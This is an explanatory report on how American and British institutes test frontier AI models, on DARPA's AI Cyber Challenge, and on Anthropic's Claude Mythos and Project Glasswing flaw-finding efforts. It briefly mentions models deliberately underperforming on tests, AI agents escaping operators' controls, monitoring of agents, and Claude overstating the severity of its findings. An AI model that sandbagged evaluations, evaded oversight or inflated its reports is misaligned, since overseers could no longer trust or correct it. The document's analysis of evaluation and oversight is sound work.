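A department that promotes American industry has an obvious interest in that conclusion, so the method matters. CAISI (2026) describes it in detail for a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The testers chose their benchmarks before they saw any results. To check that they had set the model up properly, they first reproduced a score that DeepSeek itself had reported. Some of their results were:

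| Test | Could developers see the questions? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes, in the original collection | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly not | 79% | 63% | 46% |
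| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |

To combine such results CAISI borrowed a technique from school examinations, item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as good, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

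By this measure DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 appeared to match American models that were only two months old. V4 therefore appeared about six months further behind when an independent tester used private questions.

The eight-month figure is an equally weighted average across five fields, so it depends on which fields CAISI chose. DeepSeek V4 was nearly level in mathematics and a few points behind in science, but far behind in hacking and abstract puzzles. The hacking score was an estimate based on part of the test. Developers tuning their models to familiar questions could explain some of this pattern. It can't explain all of it, because the hacking test came from a public collection and still showed one of the largest gaps.

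AISI found in July that DeepSeek V4 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, matched the hacking ability of closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. That lag is shorter than CAISI's eight months, even though hacking is one of DeepSeek's weaker fields, so CAISI's figure is best read as an estimate that could be off by a few months either way. CAISI also reported findings in China's favor, including that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to use than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks.

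The two institutes signed an agreement in April 2024 to test models together, and they tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that year. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and finished it once in ten attempts. A separate test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Moonshot's safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from trying to exploit the flaws, but it never gained full control of the target. The best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

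### What testers can't see without the company's help

The Kimi K3 test also shows how much the institutes' evaluations depend on access. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, and the institutes could run only some of their cyber tests because of the way the model was hosted. They had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, which made the estimate less certain than those for other models.

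Testers can buy access to the public version of an American model like any other customer, but that version comes with its safeguards on. Because the model's weights are secret, only the company can provide it before release, switch off the safeguards or hand over the full record of its reasoning. Without that record, it's harder to tell whether a model failed a test because it couldn't do the task or because it deliberately underperformed.

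Even then, testers can't see everything. A company can use stronger models internally that it doesn't plan to release, and an agreement limited to upcoming products would miss them. Testers also can't easily check that the version they tested is the one customers get. Mythos Preview improved noticeably in about a month, so a careful report on one version may not describe the next. AISI has begun to test the systems that companies use to monitor AI agents on their own networks, but again only because the companies gave it access.

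A company that disliked a result could stop cooperating, and neither institute could do much about it. Cooperation has continued so far. Beaumont says developers keep working with AISI because its evaluations are rigorous. The companies also get free expert testing and have reason to want a government's approval.

### How CAISI lost influence

Politics affected CAISI despite its technical reputation. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead it. The White House removed him after four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce official said the department had decided to go in a different direction. Several outlets attributed the removal to Burns's recent work at Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions and which the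 Defense Secretary had declared a risk to the military's supply chain.

The reports describe a quarrel with Anthropic, and nobody in the administration is on record raising a conflict of interest. That concern would be reasonable for a director who has just left a company the office tests, especially if he still owns its shares. But if a past job at a company out of favor with the administration is enough to disqualify someone, CAISI loses access to many of the few people who know how frontier models work.

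His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. The department told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that it expected to name a new director within weeks. In November Raman, the head of NIST, was still filling in.

In early June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report. The halt was to last while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, which assigns the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to test models' hacking ability in secret. Officials had already made CAISI take down an announcement that it would work with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Asked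 about the dispute, a White House spokeswoman said that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda and work closely together.

A stronger case for secrecy is that a detailed report on how a model breaks into systems could help attackers, and that intelligence agencies may want to compare models with methods they can't reveal. But CAISI had mostly published scores and general findings, much as AISI still does. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, accepted that the NSA had "world-class cybersecurity expertise" but still asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) argues that open results help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

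The halt was only partial. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared on NIST's website six weeks later, though it was about a Chinese model and AISI shared the work. In October CAISI, under its new name, joined the NSA and CISA in advising developers on what to do when an AI agent escapes its operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. But independent public information from the American government about American models has largely disappeared.

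OpenAI defended CAISI and called for it to have more money and responsibility. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the unit was capable of sophisticated testing. His testimony is useful because CAISI had tested OpenAI's models, but the company also has a stake in the matter, since it might well prefer a friendly civilian tester to security officials who could delay its products.

### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

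On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Export controls limit which foreigners may receive a technology, but Anthropic took both models offline entirely. The department's decision was the biggest about a frontier model that year, and CAISI's tests should have mattered in it.

Accounts differ on why it acted. The White House told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic had made Mythos available to a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) attributed the controls to concern about the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. CAISI could measure that ability, but its testers had no special knowledge of Anthropic's customer.

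CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it down, and Fall reportedly briefed officials on its abilities. Transformer concludes that this had little effect and attributes the outcome to a struggle among people close to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to help reopen access. The block was temporary. CAISI played a similarly minor role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

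Much of this account comes from unnamed sources, and elected leaders are entitled to consider more than a technical report. But the government had a competent tester in the same department that signed the order and apparently made little use of it, which is worrying.

According to ABC News, officials had asked CAISI's staff by November to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics or the technology industry will now influence its findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention, which is roughly what happened to AISI in Britain.

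### Influence in Britain

AISI has no more legal power over companies than CAISI, but it has the attention of the prime minister, Andy Burnham. On 30 November 2026 he told a parliamentary committee that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. He was quoting a letter in which AISI also said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the next meeting of the G20 group of large economies, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

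This influence has not been tested in a difficult case. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and to work with AISI, but they can still refuse. AISI has not had to tell a British government to block a product that ministers wanted, or not to restrict one that they feared. Its advice is also easier for ministers to follow because no large British company stands to lose from it.

### Bills to fund and protect CAISI

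In the United States, members of both parties want to establish CAISI in law. The Commerce Department created it by its own decision, and a later administration could close it just as easily. The AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by the Republican representative Jay Obernolte, would give it a legal basis and authorise $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026.

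Obernolte thinks CAISI should get closer to $100 million, slightly more than AISI's regular budget. FedScoop reported that at a House hearing in July he told Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, that he looked forward to working out the exact figure together.

Kratsios said that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources". An amendment to write $100 million for CAISI into the bill failed. FedScoop reports that Obernolte withdrew it because nobody yet knew what CAISI would need, while Transformer's sources blame a House rule that capped the amount at $20 million.

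Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects the smaller sum to let CAISI do its current work "a little bit better, and a little bit more". Legal status might help more than the money, because it is easier to recruit good researchers to an office that will still exist in two years.

A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise the full $100 million and move CAISI out of NIST. CAISI would license independent auditors, and frontier companies would have to hire one, though they could ignore the auditor's recommendations. Obernolte wrote the draft with the Democrat Lori Trahan, but most Democrats objected to a section overriding state AI laws, and the draft stalled. Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, State or Defense Department, since the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth. As Transformer describes them, neither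 bill would require the White House to consult CAISI before blocking or approving a model.

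## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA usually pays outsiders to do its technical work, whereas the British and American testing institutes do much of theirs with their own staff. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that ran from 2023 to 2025, DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, chose the problem, set the rules and offered $29.5 million in prizes. Teams from universities and companies built systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every finalist $50,000 in credit for using their models, and Microsoft provided cloud computing.

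The challenge targeted open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain much of it, but hospitals, power companies and telephone networks use it.

### The task

The organisers took real programs, such as the network analysis tool Wireshark, and planted flaws in them. They modelled most of the flaws on old ones but wrote them afresh, because a language model might have read about the originals in its training data. Once the final began, the rules strictly prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), a security company that competed. Each system then had to do the following:

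1. Receive the code. Some challenges covered a whole program, with a 12-hour deadline. Others covered a recent change to a program, with a six-hour deadline.
2. Find a flaw.
3. Prove that the flaw is real by producing an input that triggers it, for example by crashing the program.
4. Write a patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working.
5. Link each patch to the flaw it fixes. Some challenges also came with a warning from another tool, and the system had to decide whether it was a false alarm.

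Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a name but takes the name's length from the file it is reading. A file that gives a length of 200 proves the flaw exists by making the program write past the end of that space, which an attacker may be able to exploit. A good patch rejects any length above 64. Removing the code that reads names would also stop the crash, but it would be a bad patch because it breaks the program.

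To tell the two apart, the judges rebuilt the program with the patch, reran the proof and then ran the program's ordinary tests. They also reviewed patches by hand after the final.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who include members of three finalist teams and staff of the firm that organised the contest, give the fullest analysis of it in *SoK*. They explain that points reflected how much of a developer's time each result would save. A patch earned between three and six points, depending on speed, while proof of a vulnerability earned one or two. Teams could gain up to seven points for linking results correctly and lose as many for linking them wrongly. They also lost points for inaccuracy. A team that got half its submissions on a challenge right lost about 6% of its points there, and one that got 40% right lost 13%.

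### How the winning system worked

Team Atlanta won with ATLANTIS, a system that started from fuzzing, or automated random testing. A fuzzer takes an ordinary input, changes parts of it at random and runs the program on the result. If the changed input reaches a new part of the code, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it again. After enough repetitions, some input may cause a crash.

Fuzzers often get stuck at checks. If a program continues only when four particular bytes have the right values, a random guess has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of passing. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han et al., 2025) describes two ways around this. One is program analysis, which treats the input bytes as unknowns, follows the program's calculations and solves for values that pass the check. The other uses a language model to read the code and write a short script that generates a suitable input. The script helps when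 the input has to be a valid PDF or compressed file, because random changes usually break the format.

The parts of ATLANTIS shared their inputs. If the language model produced a file that almost triggered a flaw, the fuzzer could start from that file and might trigger the flaw by chance. ATLANTIS had eight patching agents with different designs and accepted the first patch that passed its tests. The team also trained its own model to find the code that a patching agent needed to read.

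To see what language models added, Zhang and colleagues ran fuzzing alone on the planted flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in programs written in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Six of the seven finalists each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing missed. Zhang and colleagues credit most of these finds to language models, which is plausible because several of those teams had added little else to ordinary fuzzing. They did not run the teams' systems without the language models, which would have been a better test.

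### Results

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Flaws found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Flaws patched by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 at first count |

The figures come from DARPA (2024), DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) and slides by the contest's manager, Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*. DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws in the final and later corrected the number to 63. The teams patched 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those they found. DARPA's announcement mistakenly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws identified.

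Results improved between the semifinal and the final, but it is hard to measure exactly how much. The semifinal used only five programs, and teams earned points for a patch only if they had also proved the flaw themselves, a condition DARPA dropped for the final. The commercial models had also improved in the meantime.

The number of real, unplanted flaws rose after the final. Zhang and colleagues list 25. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that the security firm Ada Logics reproduced 27, but that some did not matter for security. For example, one project warns users to expect any type of error when it processes a document, so it doesn't treat such errors as vulnerabilities.

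DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared this with the rewards companies pay for reported flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. This comparison makes the systems look cheaper than they were, because $152 is the cost of one successful submission, such as a proof or a patch, and several teams often submitted results for the same flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing and models in the final, or about $6,600 for each distinct planted flaw they found. A single team would have spent less per flaw, because the total includes work that several teams duplicated. Neither the $152 nor the $6,600 includes the cost of the two years spent building the systems.

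Team Atlanta won $4 million with 393 points. Its members came from Samsung Research and three universities, Georgia Tech in the United States and KAIST and POSTECH in South Korea. Trail of Bits, a small company in New York, won $3 million with 219 points, and Theori, a security company with staff in the United States and South Korea, won $1.5 million with 211. Of the other four finalists, three were university teams and one came from a company. The results therefore don't clearly favor companies over universities for this kind of work.

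Reliability explains most of Team Atlanta's winning margin. One Wireshark challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed the systems of Trail of Bits and Theori. Lacrosse, which finished last, lost its system when the central machine ran out of memory. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only standard techniques would have finished in the top three if it had kept working throughout. The contest therefore tested ordinary engineering at least as much as AI research.

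About one in six patches submitted by Team Atlanta and one in five submitted by Trail of Bits, two of the best teams, were wrong. Some faulty patches pass every automatic test, for example by stopping the crash without fixing its cause, so a developer still has to read the patches.

### The 2016 contest

DARPA had held a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. At the final in Las Vegas in August 2016, the teams' machines attacked one another's programs and defended their own for several hours without human help. The simplified programs ran on an operating system made for the contest, and the machines had to work from compiled code, which is much harder to read than source code. The machines relied on fuzzing and program analysis, since today's language models did not exist.

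The later contest used real software, gave the systems the source code and rewarded only defence. Language models made part of that change possible, but DARPA also chose a more useful problem. Finding flaws in programs written for a contest helps nobody outside it, whereas the 2025 systems also found flaws in software that people were using. The teams had to release their systems as open source to collect their prizes.

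### What happened to the systems

After the final, DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important software. By the time the program ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

*OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the released code of all seven systems more than half a year after the final and found the systems "largely unusable" outside the teams that had built them. The teams had designed them for the contest's cloud environment, which the organisers had since shut down. ATLANTIS, for example, needed more than 20 cloud machines. Some teams had released versions that ran on one computer, but the parts of these versions were hard to combine with those of other systems.

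Chin and colleagues, several of whom had worked on ATLANTIS, built a common platform called OSS-CRS and moved ATLANTIS onto it. ATLANTIS then found ten new flaws, three of them serious, in eight projects. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, adopted the platform in April 2026. Woeste reports that Team Atlanta later used it to find 25 flaws in 16 projects, that the team behind another finalist, FuzzingBrain, found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and that developers have fixed 36 of those 62.

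Most of these discoveries came from the teams that built the systems, so they are weak evidence that other people can use the systems. Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slow to try them. Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with fewer than five such companies. Some companies did not understand how the system would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were good enough, and others could not get permission. Trail of Bits has done better with medical devices, where it works with the US health department.

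### Have newer models overtaken them?

General-purpose models have caught up with the finalists' systems in writing patches. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes a test of ten combinations of commercial models and coding software on the 63 planted flaws from the final. The testers used default settings and wrote no special instructions. The best combinations fixed about 45 flaws correctly, compared with 33 for a combination based on an early 2025 model. The seven finalists together had patched 43.

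The newer models had an easier task, though, because the testers gave them an input that triggered each flaw. The finalists' systems had to find the flaws first and work on several programs at once. About a fifth of the patches that passed the automatic tests were wrong, even for the best combinations.

General-purpose models have also become much better at finding flaws. The security firm Forescout tested 50 models in 2026 and found that all could complete basic vulnerability research, whereas 55% of the models it tested a year earlier had failed (Infosecurity Magazine, *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos has found thousands of zero-days. In November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model designed to find and patch flaws (Johnson, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, 2026). The best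 current models, with fairly simple software around them, would therefore likely beat the 2025 systems as their teams submitted them.

The finalists' systems used the companies' models rather than competing with them. About 94% of the teams' spending on language models in the final went to Anthropic and OpenAI, and a team can switch to a newer model. Specialised software may still help. *Prism* (2026) describes a patching agent from ATLANTIS that fixed 77 of 92 flaws from the contest, at least 27 percentage points more than the alternatives its developers tested.

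Finalists also say their tools cost less. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 or more searching its code with Claude and learn very little. Trail of Bits makes a competing tool, but his point about cost is reasonable because the contest held teams to a fixed budget.

### What the government contributed

DARPA announced the contest in August 2023, about eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when it was still far from obvious that language models could repair large programs. Andrew Carney, who managed the contest, said after the semifinal that DARPA had not known whether the idea would work.

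DARPA also took measurement seriously. It published its draft scoring rules in December 2023 and asked for comments, and Trail of Bits' *Our thoughts on AIxCC’s competition format* (2024) suggested improvements. The organisers changed the rules again after the semifinal and held three unscored rounds before the final. The 63 planted flaws remained a standard test after the contest, and Team Atlanta was still using them to test new models in 2026.

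DARPA gave seven small businesses $1 million each before the semifinal, and gave each finalist $2 million and another year to improve its system. A company would have had little reason to pay so many outside teams to build software and then give it away. DARPA could also bring rival AI companies into one project. When Anthropic's normal usage limits proved too low for the final, the organisers negotiated a more than fourfold increase.

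DARPA relied on contractors for some of this work. Kudu Dynamics, a private firm, organised the competition, and Ada Logics checked the real flaws. The government's own technical contribution was knowing which problem was worth solving, what a good solution would look like and whom to hire. This takes expertise, but a small staff can do it.

The contest provides no evidence about whether government engineers could have built such systems. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) barred government bodies from entering and allowed government employees to take part only in their own time, on work unrelated to their official duties.

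The contest also doesn't explain why AI became good at hacking. If UK AISI is right that this ability is largely a by-product of better programming skills, the companies' models would have acquired it without the contest. DARPA's more distinctive choice was to reward fixing flaws more than finding them. Since then, AI has produced so many reports of flaws that volunteers struggle to check them. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports after AI-written ones overwhelmed their reviewers. A report that includes proof of the flaw and a tested patch saves reviewers much of the work.

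## Claude Mythos: a company's cyber model and the government's response

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it had decided not to release to the public because it was so good at breaking into software. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a government agency had chosen the problem and companies had supplied the models. With Mythos, Anthropic had the new ability first and decided who could use it, so government agencies had to ask for access. Anthropic also published most of what outsiders know about the results.

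### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain widely used software, so they could fix flaws in that software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. None of the eleven partners was a government agency, though Anthropic had been talking to American officials about the model.

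Anthropic had already used the model for several weeks to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

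Developers had fixed those flaws before the announcement. Describing the others would have helped attackers, so for many of them Anthropic published only a hash, or fingerprint, of the written details. Once a flaw is fixed, Anthropic can publish the details and anyone can check that they match the hash. A match proves that Anthropic had written the details by the time it published the hash, but not that the flaw is real or serious.

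Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

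### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at both finding flaws and exploiting them. In the earlier example, where a program relies on a file to give the length of a name, finding the flaw means noticing that the program doesn't check that length. Exploiting it means working out what to write past the end of the space for the name so that the computer runs the attacker's instructions instead of just crashing. Modern systems have defences against this, so exploiting such a flaw usually takes a specialist.

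Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence for each claim. To assess exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

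The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger than the early version used in several of the first tests. Some sceptics had argued that Mythos Preview and the other model were equally good, which was nearly true of the early version. Many of the older tests had also become too easy to show a difference between the two models.

Anthropic reported some of the scores in the index, but others came from testers with less stake in the result. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found continued improvement on single hacking challenges and a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. The jump in exploitation therefore looks real, although its size is uncertain.

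The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret, because no public test of that skill was still difficult enough to compare the best models. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations using Mythos Preview had published. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But these organisations also had up to $100 million of free use, so they were searching much harder than before. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

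There is some evidence that other AI tools could have found similar flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, says that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had chosen as examples, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. A better test came from curl, a file transfer program whose developers had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, but only one turned out to be a vulnerability, and its severity was low. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model found more problems, or more advanced ones, than the earlier tools had. However, curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find.

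Bruce Schneier was harsher. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and wrote that it was simply untrue that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that nobody has shown how much better Mythos is on the same budget. Its main advantage in finding flaws may be that it raises fewer false alarms. A model that can write a working exploit can use it to check whether a suspected flaw is real, so a human doesn't have to.

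### How many flaws anyone has fixed

Anthropic also scans open-source programs itself, reports flaws to the people who maintain them, and publishes a ledger of these reports. VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, has used the ledger to argue that Glasswing has achieved little. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by researcher Patrick Garrity, counted 37,966 findings by early November, with only 217 marked as fixed. Garrity could credit Anthropic with 442 entries in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, about 0.5% of the year's total.

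The public dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains gives more detail:

| Anthropic's open-source work up to 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that its models had found | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms had reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that those firms had confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Findings that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reported findings that maintainers had acknowledged | 3,635 |
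| Reported findings that maintainers had fixed | 629 |

VulnCheck's count of 217 fixes covers only entries with the status "fixed" in the ledger. The dashboard's count of 629 includes every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered Anthropic, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis. The choice of what to count also affects the trend. Since early September, VulnCheck has found only 15 more fixes, while the dashboard's count has risen from 421 to 629.

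VulnCheck's comparison with all 37,966 findings is also misleading, because nobody had told the maintainers about most of them. Maintainers had fixed 629, or about 12%, of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic had sent more than half of those reports since early September, so many maintainers had not yet had the customary 90 days to respond. A 12% rate is still low, but it is about 20 times the rate VulnCheck's numbers imply.

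Garrity's other criticisms are stronger. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the findings its outside firms reviewed were real. But those firms had reviewed only 17% of the findings, giving priority to those that looked most serious, so the rate may not apply to the rest. The 94.2% also includes real flaws whose discovery doesn't make anyone safer, because somebody else had already reported them or the maintainers don't intend to fix them.

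Duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. This is a result of delay, because the longer a finding goes unreported, the more likely someone else is to report it first. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) had already identified 18 flaws that maintainers patched before they heard from Anthropic.

Claude also exaggerates how serious its findings are. Among the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called 51.3% high or critical. Maintainers therefore can't rely on Claude's ratings to decide what to fix first, even if Mythos Preview judges severity better than earlier models, as Epoch AI thought.

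Garrity also points out that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. He takes this as a sign that Anthropic overstated the danger. The low number is weak evidence either way, since defenders try to find flaws first to stop attackers from using them.

The ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits the partners' repairs to their own products. Anthropic published figures on those in October. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds that the data came from 33 organisations and that developers had released more than 9,300 patches for these flaws and the ones Anthropic had found itself. If each patch fixed one flaw, that is about 7% of the total. Anthropic thinks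 the true number of flaws is at least five times higher because most partners didn't supply data. But the partners that found the most flaws may also have been the most likely to supply data, which could make that estimate too high.

### Why repairs take longer

A model can search thousands of programs at once, but people have to handle each finding. Someone has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. A maintainer then has to design a patch that doesn't break the program, test it and release it, and users have to install it. According to Anthropic, serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and several maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

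Part of the backlog is at Anthropic. By November, its outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of those they reviewed. Some of the others were probably duplicates. Anthropic says that it and its partners have also confirmed many flaws that they haven't had the capacity to report.

In October Anthropic began letting maintainers request scans and sort through the results themselves. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). This clears Anthropic's queue by moving the work of checking reports to the maintainers. Of 34 such reports that curl published, 19 described no vulnerability, six described minor ones and nine were awaiting a decision. Because it receives so many reports, curl now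 accepts those of low or medium severity only in public.

KIberblick's much smaller scanning project checks every finding and produces proof before contacting a maintainer. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 programs, and the maintainers have fixed 80% of them. These figures are self-reported, and 15 maintainers are easier to support than 680. Still, the result is a good reason to think that careful checking matters more than the number of findings.

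Money and ownership also affect how quickly flaws are patched. In May Anthropic released a tool that lets companies scan their own code with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos. Within three weeks they had used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. At that time open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The companies employ people who know the code and can change it without asking anyone, while many open-source maintainers are volunteers.

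The people who maintain each program therefore have most of the skill needed to repair it. Anthropic can pay security firms to check reports, and its models can draft patches, but somebody who knows the program still has to read the patches, as Team Atlanta's test showed. Intelligence agencies have the same difficulty. The NSA may have people who are excellent at finding flaws, but they don't know FFmpeg as well as its maintainers do and can't release a new version of it.

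### The British government's trial

Government departments maintain some code of their own, which they can fix themselves. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (June 2026) describes a month-long attempt by nine British government organisations to fix their own code with frontier models. The centre is a partnership between the NCSC and AISI's parent department, and specialists from the NCSC and AISI helped.

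The teams met in person every week. The organisers gave them access to models, let them build their own tools and passed on what worked. The teams scanned only code that the government had already published. Departments had checked this code before publication, so they could share it with an AI company without much further review. Attackers could also read it, so finding the flaws was more urgent.

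One team built a chain of six AI agents. The first sorted the findings, and each later agent checked and challenged the work of those before it. In one case, an agent lowered a flaw's rating after finding a backup mechanism. A person then checked every line before anyone reported a problem. Another team ran ordinary scanning programs, then had a model follow up the results and look for ways to combine small flaws into an attack. A third wrote five sets of instructions, based on an audit of hundreds of services, so that other staff could repeat the checks.

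The teams made 407 findings. Some were critical, including flaws that let an outsider skip the login, read private data or run commands on a government machine. The departments fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

One of these flaws was in the code for an important digital service. The code was on GitHub, where strangers can propose changes to a program. GitHub can run automatic jobs on a proposed change, with special protections if it comes from an unknown person. But this project also had an old job that ran whenever somebody commented on a proposal, and it copied part of the comment into a command. A stranger could therefore hide instructions in a comment, and GitHub's machine would run them. An attacker might then have stolen the passwords the job used and taken control of the code.

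The models cost £13,000 to run, or about £32 per finding. That is cheap, but it excludes the time of staff and specialists. The 407 findings also include flaws that departments already knew about and had protected against. The centre doesn't say how many were new or how many were critical, and it reports no comparison with ordinary scanners used alone on the same code. It does say the models could trace a flaw from one service to another, which ordinary scanners can't do.

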